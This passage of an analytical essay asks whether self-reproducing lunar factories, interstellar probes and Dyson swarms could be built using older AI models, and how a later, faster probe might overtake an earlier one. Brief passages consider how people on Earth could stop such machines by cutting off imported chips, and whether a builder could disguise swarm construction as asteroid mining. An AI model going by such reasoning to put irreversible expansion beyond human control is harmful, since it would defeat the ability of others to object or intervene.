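Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has made much more ambitious forecasts. He expects Starship to fly daily in 2027, according to Aviation Week's *Elon Musk Sees SpaceX Achieving Daily Starship Flights In 2027*. He also told investors in August 2026 that it would one day lift more than a million tonnes a year, and probably ten million eventually. Lifting a million tonnes a year would take about 39 flights a day at 70 tonnes per flight, more than thirty times the rate SpaceX has requested for Starbase. If he is right, Starship could lift the imports for a thousand lunar factories in less than a week. Kovac notes that Musk's timelines do not always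 hold.

On the same call, Musk described a plan for factories on the Moon, staffed largely by robots, that would make satellites for running AI. An electromagnetic launcher on the surface would send the finished satellites into space. According to Wall, he mentioned making solar panels and radiators there. Both are bulky and much simpler than chips, so the plan could benefit from partial closure, with Earth supplying the parts that are light and difficult to make. Musk gave investors few details about the robot workforce. A factory that can make satellites also can't necessarily make another factory.

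### What holds the factory back

For a small private group, the obstacle is industrial resources, because the group has no rocket that can reach the Moon and no way to build the seed.

A spacefaring state, or a company like SpaceX, could probably launch a seed within a few years. The bottleneck for them is materials processing, because nobody has built a plant that turns lunar soil into all the parts of another plant. The 1980 team proposed getting there in four steps. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. The robot would then assemble other products, then make its own parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from raw soil. The team expected the last step to be the hardest. Launch would become the bottleneck only later, if the factory worked but still needed a few percent of its parts from Earth.

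This is partly a design problem. An older model could help by searching for alloys without rare elements, or by checking thousands of parts against the tools that would make them. The 1980 team had a procedure for such checks and found it cumbersome. Engineers would still have to run the furnaces, wait for the bearings to wear out and try again, but they could do all of this on Earth with artificial lunar soil before launching anything.

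Nothing in the published designs clearly requires an idea that human engineers couldn't come up with. For an actor with rockets and decades to spend, an older model is probably irrelevant because people can do the design without it, although it could save them years. This conclusion is less certain than the one about the bomb, since no one has built such a factory. A frontier model might invent a compact way to make chips, which would be a great advantage, but a builder who could ship chips from Earth would not have to wait for that invention.

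An older model might make more difference as labour. Metzger and colleagues plan for people on Earth to steer the first robots, despite a round-trip signal delay of about two and a half seconds. At one operator per robot and three shifts a day, 100,000 robots would require 300,000 people. A model that could steer the robots would replace these operators, so the project would need far fewer people willing to take part. The proposal doesn't require very intelligent robots, only ones that can improve through simple reward and punishment by the time the factories stop depending on Earth.

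Physical skill may still be the harder requirement. Ellery's *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that language models suit the human social world better than the physical one, because they do not learn by sensing and moving. If so, an older model might be unable to maintain a lunar factory.

Dependence on imported parts also gives people on Earth a way to stop the project. If they end the shipments, a factory with 96% closure stops growing, and its existing machines fail as their chips wear out. They would lose that control if the factory made its own chips. A probe sent to another star would have to make its own chips, because nobody could resupply it.

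## A self-reproducing probe to another star

A self-reproducing probe has to cross to another star, slow down, find suitable rock, extract materials, turn them into parts, and assemble and fuel a second probe. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) argues that it would more likely be a collection of different machines that can reproduce only as a group than a single machine that copies itself. It would be similar to the lunar factory, but it would have an engine and receive no deliveries from Earth.

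Sending a probe to another star is cheap if the trip can take tens of thousands of years, but having it stop there and build a second probe is far harder. A nonprofit group near Seattle is trying to raise $15 million for a probe that would reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, in 80,000 years, according to Boyle's *Fermi Explorer team plans to launch a probe* (2026). Werner's *Space Entrepreneur Wants To Prove There Are Aliens By Sending A Probe* (2026) adds that the plan relies on an AI's suggestion that it would work.

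### Freitas's 1980 design

Robert Freitas, an editor of the lunar factory study, also sketched a probe in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). He started from Daedalus, a British design for an uncrewed fusion rocket that would fly past Barnard's star, six light years away. A probe that stops there must also carry fuel for braking, and accelerating that fuel takes a much bigger rocket. Slowing a 1,000-tonne payload takes a fuelled vehicle of 107,000 tonnes. Accelerating that vehicle takes another stage, which brings the launch mass to 10.7 million tonnes.

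The probe accelerates for four years to 12% of the speed of light, coasts for 43 years, turns round and brakes for another four. It then enters orbit around a small moon of a gas giant and lands its seed, which weighs 443 tonnes, or about 500 with its repair robots and power supply.

The seed would need 390,000 years to build a new probe by itself, so it first spends 500 years making more machines like its own. Its mass after t years is 443 × e^(0.0133t) tonnes, which doubles about every 52 years and grows the seed into a factory of 346,000 tonnes. The factory then builds one complete probe in the next 500 years, so the first copy leaves about a thousand years after landing, and later ones could follow every 500 years. If the factory grew for another 500 years before starting on probes, it could build three every two years.

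Fuel makes up 94% of a finished probe. About 21 balloon-borne plants would float in the gas giant's atmosphere and collect ten million tonnes of deuterium and helium-3, the light isotopes the engines burn. A fleet of 100 tankers would carry the fuel to the moon. The tankers and balloons, including replacement balloons, account for half the factory's mass. But they work while other machines dig and smelt, so collecting fuel does not by itself explain the long wait.

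Miners would process 60 billion tonnes of rock, about two thirds of it for molybdenum alone. Freitas thought that a probe made from more common elements might need a tenth of the mass or time, or less.

Computers have to manage all this for a thousand years without help. They choose the moon from a distance, lay out the factory, look for ore, schedule thirteen kinds of robot and deal with emergencies. Freitas wrote that even the simpler Daedalus mission called for "lateral thinking and intuition". He did not explain how to build such a computer, but assumed one at least ten times as complex as the Daedalus machine and estimated its mass. The full instructions come to about nine trillion bits. He allowed nine tonnes for each of six copies, though one copy would now fit on a memory card.

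### A probe for the near future

In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) asked how much of this engineers could do with existing or near-term technology. Their probe weighs 70 kilograms, and its body is about the size of a very large suitcase. A robotic arm scoops up metal powder and carbon-rich material from asteroids. The probe mixes them into a metal clay and prints plate-like parts, which the arm assembles.

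The probe can make 47 of the 70 kilograms in each copy of itself, a closure of 67%, which Borgue and Hein round to 70%. The other 23 kilograms are mostly chips, sensors, radios and solar cells, and the probe carries a set of these from Earth for every copy it will make. A printer that could make electronics would weigh more than 100 kilograms and would be hard to copy.

An ordinary probe, without mining and printing equipment, would weigh about 25 kilograms. Each copy saves only about two kilograms of launch mass, because the probe mostly copies its own copying equipment. Borgue and Hein estimate that launching a self-reproducing probe becomes cheaper only after about 17 copies.

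| | Freitas | Borgue and Hein |
|---|---|---|
| Mass at launch | 10.7 million tonnes | 70 kg, plus parts for the copies |
| Share it can copy | essentially all | about two thirds |
| Source of material | a moon and a gas giant | asteroids |
| Power | nuclear fusion | sunlight |
| Range | other stars | the Solar System |
| Control | computers on board | computers on board and people on Earth |

Borgue and Hein's design needs much less from its onboard computers, because people on Earth would still handle some tasks, including part of the navigation. In 2020 they considered immature AI the most prominent constraint on the design, and thought running a factory like Freitas's would take something like artificial general intelligence. AI has improved a great deal since then, but spacecraft still depend on people. The mining company AstroForge hopes to fly a mission in 2027 that would be the first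 to need no commands from the ground after separation, according to Wall's *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (2026).

A probe at another star could not be controlled from Earth, because a reply to a question sent from Alpha Centauri would take more than eight years to arrive. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), which Hein co-wrote, identifies the AI's main task on such a probe as adapting the probe's design to whatever materials it finds. The AI would therefore have to do design work as well as supervise construction.

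### A metallurgist's doubts

In July 2026 Peter Marinko, a metallurgist based in Sweden who has spent his career in industrial process engineering, questioned the idea of self-reproducing probes on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), he complains that writers worry about propulsion and AI but give only one sentence to the hardest part, which is mining local material and building a copy. Readers sent dozens of replies, and he answered them three days later in *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026).

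He starts with concentrating ore, which he considers much harder than digging it up. On Earth, processing plants separate useful minerals from waste by letting them settle or float in water, but an asteroid has neither liquid water nor enough gravity. Magnets and electric fields might work instead, but nobody has shown that they do on an industrial scale, and they work poorly on fine, clinging, electrically charged dust.

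Readers replied that a probe could spin its plant to imitate gravity, and that some asteroids contain nickel-iron that is already metal. Ellery, the engineer who proposes replacing chips with vacuum tubes, describes a way to purify this metal without melting it. Carbon monoxide turns nickel into a gas at 55 °C, and the nickel can later be recovered from the gas. Iron requires 175 °C and a hundred times atmospheric pressure. These are good answers for iron and nickel if the probe picks the right asteroid, but they help less with a scarce metal such as molybdenum.

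A furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, which must itself be made in a furnace. Readers suggested melting metal without a lining by suspending it in a magnetic field. Marinko accepted this for nickel-iron, although the exposed metal would lose more heat than it would in a lined furnace. Extracting metal from its oxide still requires a hot, closed vessel. One reader, recalling a friend's research, thought engineers could develop suitable processes for space in a decade or two, and Marinko called this a fair estimate.

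Almost all electrical insulation on Earth is plastic made from oil or gas. Readers pointed out that carbon-rich meteorites are 3 to 5% organic material, so a probe would have raw material for plastic. Marinko agreed that carbon is plentiful but said the probe would still have to concentrate it. He also considers glass and ceramic insulation too brittle and heavy to be an easy substitute. Ellery's list of materials includes silicone, a flexible plastic that a factory could make from silicon and simple gases, so insulation looks like a solvable problem.

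Marinko and a reader who knows the industry agreed that chips are the worst obstacle, and Marinko admitted that he had no solution. Freitas's numbers do not help much. More than a third of his seed consists of robots for making and assembling electronics, but he estimated their mass by replacing each worker in a chip factory with a one-tonne robot. This estimate leaves out the thousands of suppliers the factory depends on.

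Some readers objected that living things already copy themselves completely. Marinko replied that life manages this by tolerating errors, losing most of its offspring and taking billions of years. A bacterium never has to make a bearing accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre. Anyone who let a probe reproduce as loosely as life does would be seeding a biosphere, with no control over what it became. He argues that this would not be an engineering project. He is right if the builder wants a particular result, but someone who only wanted to start something irreversible might not care what the biosphere became.

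### Ageing on the way

A probe also has to work when it arrives. Marinko points out that engineers have almost no experience with machines that run for more than about fifty years. The Voyager spacecraft are about that old, and they run on backup systems with many instruments switched off. Over thousands of years, radiation damages materials, solder joints slowly change, and tin grows fine whiskers that can short-circuit electronics. The repair robots age too, and between stars they cannot mine material for spare parts.

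A faster probe doesn't have to last as long, but it hits dust harder. Freitas's probe would fly for 51 years, about as long as the Voyagers have lasted, while the $15 million probe would have to survive 1,600 times as long. Ellery gives the example of a dust grain five thousandths of a millimetre across, with a mass of a trillionth of a kilogram. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would hit it with about 450 joules, roughly the energy of a pistol bullet.

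In Freitas's design, much of the ageing also happens in the factory rather than in flight, and the factory has to run for a thousand years. It can at least replace its own parts, and Freitas allows 154,000 tonnes of spares and workshops for the 500 years it spends building a probe. He got that figure by scaling up the allowance for a 50-year flight of Daedalus, which is also only a paper design. Actual ageing could be much worse than he estimated, as it was for the American weapons designers who trusted their calculations.

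### When the parts run out

Alex Tolley, a reader, suggested a way to avoid full self-reproduction. A factory ship would travel from star to star and use local material to build ordinary probes that could not copy themselves. The ship would carry the parts it could not make. Marinko liked the idea but thought it proved his point, because the ship would have to stop when those parts ran out.

If the ship carries a stock S of imported parts and each copy uses v, it can build S/v copies. If the copies also reproduce but draw on the same stock, they use it up sooner without raising the total. The table shows how many copies of a 70-kilogram probe, like Borgue and Hein's, could be built with one tonne of imported parts.

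| Closure | Imported parts per copy | Copies from one tonne of parts | Complete doublings before the parts run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 23 kg | 43 | 5 |
| 90% | 7 kg | 142 | 7 |
| 99% | 0.7 kg | 1,428 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.07 kg | 14,285 | 13 |
| 100% | none | no limit | no limit |

Cutting the share of imported parts in each copy tenfold allows only three or four more doublings. If one tonne of imported parts had to supply a copy for each of the roughly hundred billion stars in our galaxy, each copy could use no more than ten millionths of a gram.

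Large probes need higher closure, because a small seed has to grow into something huge. Freitas's factory and the first new probe together weigh 906,000 tonnes without fuel. At 99.9% closure, a single copy would require 906 tonnes of imports, nearly the entire payload. If the imports were light electronics, they would make up a smaller share of the mass, but the probe would still need almost perfect closure to reproduce even once.

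An expansion that ends can still be irreversible, since nobody could call back a thousand probes on their way to other stars. But it could not spread through the galaxy unless one of the factories later became able to make the missing parts. People at home could send new designs by radio, as Ellery notes, but sending chips would be much harder.

### Invention or patience

The need for new design is clearer here than for the bomb or the lunar factory. Even with unlimited rockets, fuel and money, nobody could launch a working self-reproducing probe today, because nobody knows how to build its fusion engine, fit a chip industry into its seed or keep it running unattended for centuries. Unlike the builder of a lunar factory, the probe's builder cannot import whatever is too difficult to make.

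A working design would also replace most of the industry needed to build the probe. Freitas estimated that building his probe directly would cost about $100 trillion. He also described a much cheaper route, in which people land one seed factory on a moon in our Solar System and let it build the first probe. They would deliver about 500 tonnes of machinery instead of assembling 10.7 million tonnes themselves. This route would take about a thousand years, and anyone who objected could go there during that time and switch the factory off.

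None of this shows that the design takes superhuman ability. Marinko does not think that physics forbids such a probe. He asks for a complete account of the process, with quantities, from raw rock to finished part. He has begun one himself, a paper design called Project Hephaistos, with a public list of every component the probe cannot make. People or a capable older model could do this work, though it is long and needs care. Someone would then have to build furnaces and run trial batches, some of which would fail, and a lunar factory would be a good place to do that.

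A frontier model could shorten some of this work. Ellery expects copying to take a few years at most, which would make a full rehearsal practical, and a model might find a design that copies itself faster. But reasoning alone could not establish how a bearing behaves after three centuries. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat and radiation, but they have to assume that accelerated ageing resembles natural ageing.

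The need for chips is the strongest reason to think that superhuman design might be necessary. If vacuum tubes or other simple electronics can't run the factory, the project may need an invention that people and older AI models never make.

Even on a 51-year flight, the AI that chooses the landing site will be half a century behind the frontier, unless someone at home sends a newer model by radio. The builder therefore needs a model that can do the job despite being out of date when it arrives. A rehearsal in the Solar System would test most of the necessary skills, but not how well the model handles the unfamiliar materials of another star system.

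An older model is probably not good enough for a builder in a hurry unless it can already solve the chip problem. A builder with a space industry and several centuries might succeed with human engineers or an older model, though a single missing invention could stop them. A reflection lasting centuries would give them that time. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* suggests that idealistic groups might pay for probes once the technology exists, and after one successful test, they could copy the design instead of repeating the work.

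## Capturing the Sun's energy and launching to other galaxies

Most of the mass of Freitas's probe is fuel for accelerating. A launcher in the Solar System could supply that energy instead, and the Sun emits far more than any fleet of probes would need. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) combines these ideas in a plan for humanity to surround the Sun with solar collectors and use about six hours of their power to launch self-reproducing probes to every galaxy we can still reach.

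A very large number of solar collectors would orbit the Sun as a Dyson swarm. People could later switch the swarm off, but they could not restore the planet they had made it from or recall the probes.

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford, were arguing that if a civilization can spread to millions of galaxies this easily, it is harder to explain why no aliens have reached us. For that argument, they only had to show that such a launch is possible, which is much easier than showing how to do it.

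### Two premises

They call their method exploratory engineering, which means looking for machines that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. They admit that the second condition is much harder to check than the first, so they adopt two premises to help judge it.

The first is that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature. An acorn weighs about a gram, runs on sunlight and builds an oak tree that makes more acorns. A very small machine should therefore be able to build a very large industry.

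The second is that machines can take over any task anyone can perform, including building more machines and factories. Armstrong and Sandberg cite NASA's 1980 design for a lunar factory and expect later generations to improve on it. If they are right, taking apart even a planet requires only time, energy and a first set of equipment.

They expect both abilities within the next few millennia. Their timetable for the swarm starts only after that, so in their second premise they assume that the step still holding up the lunar factory has already been achieved.

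### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg would build the swarm from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. A third of the sunlight the collectors catch becomes usable power at Mercury. A tenth of that power is used to lift material off the planet, which takes about nine million joules per kilogram, and the rest goes to refining and losses. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and turning rock into a working collector in orbit takes five years.

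Sunlight at Mercury carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors supplies three gigawatts. A tenth of that power can lift 33 kilograms of material off the planet each second. The collectors weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. In five years, the first square kilometre can therefore lift enough material for about 670 more. At that rate, each collector generates as much energy as was used on it in less than three days.

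The new collectors send their power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. On these assumptions, the planet is gone after 31 years and 85 days. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that 99% of the material leaves in the last four years, which means the swarm doubles about every seven months.

The claim that a swarm would take only decades to build still appears in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), which considers using a swarm to remove gas from the Sun. But the calculation behind it accounts for energy but not for the machines. Miners would have to remove an average of 2.6 trillion tonnes a second in the project's last four years, and the model assumes that enough diggers, refineries and launchers exist to do it.

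*3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes rebuilding the model with refining costs added, and favors mining asteroids. It estimates that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years, but calls this range a subjective opinion. The new model has not been published.

A reader of the post suggested considering how quickly the machines can double. A 100-tonne seed like the lunar factory's would have to double about 62 times to match the mass of Mercury, which would take about five years at one doubling a month and 62 years at one a year. Machines that cannot copy themselves would never reach that mass. The 31-year figure is therefore a reasonable guess only for someone who already has machines that reproduce quickly.

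### Waste heat

Heat would be a problem even for machines that could work without stopping. Towards the end of Mercury's disassembly, much of the Sun's output would reach the planet, and any energy that did not lift material would heat it. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman calculates that the Sun's full output would heat the surface to about 97,000 kelvin.

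Mercury can lose heat only by radiating it into space, so the temperature the machines can survive limits how fast they can work. Taking the whole planet apart requires 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The table shows how long that would take if each joule of lifting work produced one joule of waste heat.

| Surface temperature (kelvin) | What happens at about that temperature | Minimum time to take Mercury apart |
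|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | rock and iron stay solid | 13,500 years |
| 2,000 | rock and iron melt | 840 years |
| 3,000 | rock and iron boil | 170 years |
| 4,000 | the most heat-resistant known material melts | 50 years |

These times are optimistic. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting, which could make the job up to nine times longer. They worry about how to cool Mercury's core but do not calculate how hot the surface would get.

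Their timetable for the whole planet therefore looks wrong, but a swarm does not need a whole planet. thequantummilkman suggests lighter collectors, or mining asteroids, which are spread out and have little gravity. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026), a paper about traces that alien civilizations might leave, puts the lower limit on a collector's weight at about 0.8 grams per square metre. Anything lighter would drift away, because sunlight would push it outwards harder than gravity pulled it in. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a complete swarm at that limit would weigh 2 × 10^20 kilograms, less than a thousandth of Mercury's mass and less than a tenth of the asteroid belt's.

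At Mercury's distance, the swarm would cover a smaller area and weigh about 3.4 × 10^19 kilograms. Lifting the material, including an equal mass of waste rock, would take about four and a half years at 1,000 kelvin, compared with 13,500 years for the whole planet. Real collectors would also need frames and generators, but even if the swarm weighed ten times as much, the lifting would take only 45 years. A better collector would therefore avoid most of the mining and heat.

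A finished swarm also needs upkeep. *Ground to Dust* (2025) argues that collisions would destroy an abandoned swarm, and that machines might have to tend a swarm for millions of years to prevent this. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) suggests stacking the orbits in parallel to reduce collisions. Upkeep matters much less to someone who needs the swarm only long enough to launch some probes than to someone who wants to own the Sun's energy indefinitely.

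### What a launch costs

Armstrong and Sandberg would launch the probes with a coilgun, a long row of electromagnets that pull a projectile along, or something similar. They assume that half of the energy it uses becomes the probe's kinetic energy. Because the launcher accelerates the probe, the probe needs a rocket only to slow down.

The part that lands and copies itself, which they call the replicator, weighs 30 grams in their main design. They also calculate the energy needed for a 500-tonne replicator, about the weight of Freitas's seed. The table shows how long a complete swarm would take to launch a whole fleet, and how much energy a single launch with the 30-gram replicator would need. The world's total energy supply in 2025 was just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10^20 joules, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026).

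| Braking rocket | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Number of probes | 231 million | 1.52 billion | 165 billion | 165 billion |
| Swarm time for the fleet, 30-gram replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
| Swarm time for the fleet, 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |
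| World energy supply used by one launch, 30-gram replicator | 1.6 years | 3.0 years | 3.9 days | 16 hours |

The launch energy is proportional to the replicator's mass, because a heavier replicator needs a proportionally heavier rocket. A 500-tonne replicator weighs about 17 million times as much as a 30-gram one, which is also the ratio of 11,400 years to six hours. Someone who could design the smaller replicator would therefore need about one 17-millionth of the energy.

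Einstein's formula gives a probe's kinetic energy as (γ − 1)mc², where m is the probe's mass, c is the speed of light, and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²) at speed v. At 80% of light speed, γ is 1.67, so a 15-tonne probe carries 9.0 × 10^20 joules. The launcher uses twice that, or three years of the world's energy supply. The Energy Institute's review also reports that two thirds of that supply ends up as wasted heat, so the launch would take about nine years' worth of the useful part.

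A one-kilogram probe at 99% of light speed has 5.47 × 10^17 joules of kinetic energy. The preprint gives ten times that figure for a single probe, but its total for the whole fleet matches the lower one. Launching this probe would take 1.09 × 10^18 joules, or 16 hours of the world's energy supply. It needs so little energy because it has no braking rocket, which means it would fly straight through a nearby galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg would aim such probes at the most distant galaxies, where the expansion of the universe would do some or all of the braking.

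The antimatter probe's figure of 3.9 days is also low, but it includes making the fuel and assumes that half the energy used to do so ends up in the antimatter, which is far more than any existing method achieves.

Sending probes more slowly saves more energy than improving their engines. The fusion probe weighs 15 tonnes because it has to brake from 80% of light speed. At 50%, a probe with the same kind of rocket and replicator would weigh 20 kilograms at launch, and sending it would take about eight hours of the world's energy supply. The slower probes could reach 116 million galaxies instead of 762 million, but spreading even that far would be irreversible enough for most purposes.

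The launcher has to be enormous to avoid crushing the probe, even if a large state could supply eight hours of the world's energy. At an acceleration of 1,000 times Earth's gravity, reaching half of light speed takes a track more than nine times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Getting the 15-tonne probe to 80% of light speed would take a track 41 times that distance, and the launch would last eleven hours and draw more than 2,000 times the world's average power. A launch without a swarm would therefore need a huge store of energy as well as a large space industry.

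With a swarm, energy is no longer scarce. Launching even the 500-tonne replicator, which weighs 250 million tonnes with its fusion rocket, would take about four minutes of the complete swarm's output, compared with 50 million years of Earth's present energy supply.

The 30-gram fleet does not need a complete swarm either, because a thousandth of one could launch all 1.52 billion fusion probes in about 250 days. Overheating Mercury would therefore delay a full swarm much more than it would delay the probes.

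### Thirty grams

Nobody has built or tested anything like a 30-gram replicator. It would have to land on an asteroid, mine it, and build an industry that could eventually make its own swarm and launcher. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine something like a centipede with roots, equipped with lasers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry. They show convincingly that its instructions would fit in that mass, since DNA can store about 10^21 bits per gram.

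The acorn is weaker evidence for the rest. Marinko's reply to readers who pointed to living things applies here too, since an oak doesn't have to make a computer chip or a rocket. An acorn also grows in soil that other living things have enriched, with air and water around it, while a 30-gram machine would have to start on a bare asteroid.

The calculation also assumes that the probe burns its own engine and tanks as it slows, until only the 30-gram replicator remains. When the probe still has to slow by a tenth of the speed of light, the replicator, fusion engine and remaining fuel together weigh less than 100 grams, and it is hard to imagine a fusion engine that small.

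Armstrong and Sandberg think rocket efficiency and dust are the weakest parts of their design. If the fusion rocket turned half as much of its fuel into energy, the probe would weigh about 3,000 tonnes instead of 15, and launching the fleet would take about 50 days of the swarm's output instead of six hours.

Dust is a worse problem. At these speeds, a grain far too small to see would hit with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each probe has a frontal area of only one square centimetre while it coasts, and conclude that sending two fusion probes to each galaxy would be enough for one to arrive. But a 15-tonne probe that thin would be 150 kilometres long if it were as dense as water. With a frontal area of 100 square centimetres and no shield, tens of trillions of probes would be needed for each of the most distant galaxies, according to their formula.

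Nearer targets need far fewer probes, because the number required rises exponentially with distance. By the same formula, about three probes would be enough for Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, even if each had a frontal area of one square metre, although the thicker dust inside our own galaxy could still destroy them on the way out.

The blogger Beren has worked out a sturdier probe design. Each probe carries a payload of about a tonne, plus 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment, and flies at 90% of light speed. It brakes with a magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that pushes against the thin gas around the target galaxy. Beren considers rocket braking hopeless at that speed. Armstrong and Sandberg knew about magnetic sails but left them out to keep their assumptions conservative.

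Beren would send 100 to 1,000 probes to each galaxy to allow for failures. Launching one 50-tonne probe at the same 50% efficiency would take about 19 years of the world's energy supply, but launching a trillion would take about 0.1% of the Sun's output for a few thousand years. Although the payload is about 33,000 times as heavy as the 30-gram replicator, energy still would not limit the plan once somebody has a swarm. Keeping complex machinery working for billions of years is far harder than supplying the energy, and Beren mostly assumes that engineers will find a way.

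### A smaller swarm at Mars

A less ambitious design shows more clearly what building a swarm would involve. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, proposes putting 5.5 billion satellites in orbit around Mars, each weighing about 290 kilograms and carrying a folding mirror 20 metres across. The mirrors would reflect sunlight to power stations on Mars, which would beam electricity to Earth. Smith, then a physics undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, designed the swarm to replace the 18.5 terawatts that humanity used in 2019.

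Smith prefers Mars because spacecraft can reach it more easily and because parts of Mercury heat up to 449 °C during the day. Most of Mercury's iron is in its core, and iron makes up only about 1% of the crust, so the first collectors there would need other metals.

The swarm would deliver 0.74 to 2.77% of the sunlight it collects to Earth as electricity. The paper's abstract wrongly gives this as a share of the Sun's total output, of which the mirrors would intercept less than two trillionths. Smith also places Mars at 1.88 times Earth's distance from the Sun instead of 1.52, so each mirror would collect about 50% more sunlight than Smith calculates.

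The main lesson of Smith's simulation is that the number of launchers limits how fast the swarm can be built. Each electromagnetic launcher fires one satellite into orbit every five seconds, so a single launcher would take about 870 years to launch all 5.5 billion. With only one launcher, the swarm does not reach its target within 125 years, even when 90% of its power goes into expanding it. When the builders add one launcher a year, they finish in 47 years.

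Repaying the energy used in manufacturing also takes much longer than at Mercury. Smith guesses that each satellite, including its share of the growing infrastructure, takes a trillion joules to make. By Smith's figures, it supplies about 18 kilowatts of electricity on Mars in full sunlight, so it needs nearly two years to repay that energy, compared with less than three days for Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors. This is partly because sunlight is weaker at Mars. But Smith also allows about 19 times as much energy per kilogram, and running factories on another planet could take even more.

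Smith does not rely on full automation either. The first robots would build a base alone, but people would follow about two years later to repair machines and handle complicated jobs, because people are more dexterous and react better to surprises. Earth would keep supplying some materials. This brings the plan closer to what engineers could attempt with foreseeable machines, although its 1.6 billion tonnes of satellites would still far exceed any space project so far.

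If used at Mars, the swarm's power would launch a 15-tonne probe in about seven months. A swarm that is tiny compared with the Sun could therefore power an irreversible launch, if somebody had a working probe and a track to launch it from.

### Where a better model would help

Anyone trying to launch an intergalactic probe without a Dyson swarm is limited by energy and the launcher. An AI model's reasoning cannot replace either, so having an older model makes no difference to a small group or to a state with no industry in space.

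For a state that does have such an industry, the bottleneck in building a swarm is automation. The collectors are simple, and Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a major government could already set up a small mine on Mercury that sent material to a factory in orbit. But nobody can make that mine and factory multiply until they consume a large part of a planet. Once the factories worked, most of the remaining job would be repetition. An older AI model would probably be good enough to run and repair them, though a newer one would save time.

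Better design matters most for the replicator, where it could reduce the energy needed for launch by a factor of millions. A frontier model might design one weighing grams or kilograms. But the owner of a swarm could launch a heavier replicator instead of waiting, since the swarm would collect the extra energy in only minutes. The builder would still need a working replicator, and if older models cannot design one, more energy will not solve that problem.

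Building a swarm would also give other people time to object. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that a builder might pass off the early stages as asteroid mining, but gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and even then not for long. One commenter doubts that it would work, because developing the technology would take a research effort larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide.

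## Whether a later, faster probe can overtake an earlier one

Nobody can recall a probe on its way to another star, but a faster probe launched later may still arrive first. Suppose one group launches slow probes designed by an older AI model, and everyone else later uses better AI to build faster ones. If the faster probes settle most of the targets first, the early launch will have much less effect than the group had hoped.

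Suppose the target is d light-years away, and the early and later probes travel at speeds v1 and v2, expressed as fractions of the speed of light. The early probe takes d/v1 years and the later one takes d/v2. The later probe therefore arrives first if it leaves less than d(1/v1 − 1/v2) years after the early one. Sandberg (2018) derives the same condition in *Space races*.

| Early probe's speed | Later probe's speed | Distance (light-years) | Delay the later probe can make up |
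|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 4.2 (the nearest star) | about 3 years |
| 50% | 80% | 100,000 (roughly the width of our galaxy) | 75,000 years |
| 98% | 99% | 1 million | about 10,000 years |

Three years is very little time to notice a launch, agree on a response, and design, test and build a faster probe. Even with a superb AI model, a civilization could hardly do all this in time unless it already had probes ready to launch.

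The same condition gives the distance at which later probes overtake earlier ones. If the later probes travel at 80% of light speed and the earlier ones at 50%, the later probes take the lead about 13 light-years out if they leave ten years late, and about 133 light-years out if they leave a century late. At the density of stars that Sandberg uses, about 40 stars lie within the smaller distance and 40,000 within the larger. Our galaxy has roughly a hundred billion stars, so a century's head start would secure less than a millionth of them.

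Nothing travels faster than light, so better design can make up a delay of at most d(1/v1 − 1) years, where d is the distance in light-years and v1 is the early probe's speed as a fraction of light speed. If the early probe flies at 99% of light speed, that limit is about 15 days at the nearest star and about a thousand years at 100,000 light-years. Overtaking therefore depends on the older model's design being slow. After centuries of reflection, an older model might well know how to build probes close to the physical limit, and a newer model could then hardly improve on them.

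Over billions of light-years, the expansion of the universe acts as a drag on any civilization spreading slower than light, according to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026). In a single flight, a slow probe cannot reach many of the galaxies that a fast one can, however early it leaves. But a slow probe could stop and accelerate again. Sandberg reports that doing so every billion years would take a probe at 50% of light speed 86% further, almost as far as a non-stop probe at 80% would get.

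### When waiting pays

Someone who expects to be overtaken has a reason not to launch. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this the incentive trap. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) states as a postulate that whenever anyone launches a probe, one launched later will arrive before it.

The postulate fails for short trips. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimates that the top speed of vehicles has doubled about every 15 years, from a steam locomotive in 1804 to the Voyager 1 spacecraft. At that rate, waiting a year shortens a trip by about 4.5%. If the trip takes less than about 22 years, this saves less than a year, so waiting means arriving later. A probe to Alpha Centauri should leave once it can reach 19.6% of light speed. For 70 Ophiuchi, 16.6 light-years away, a builder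 who can already reach 20% should wait another 25 years and leave at 57%.

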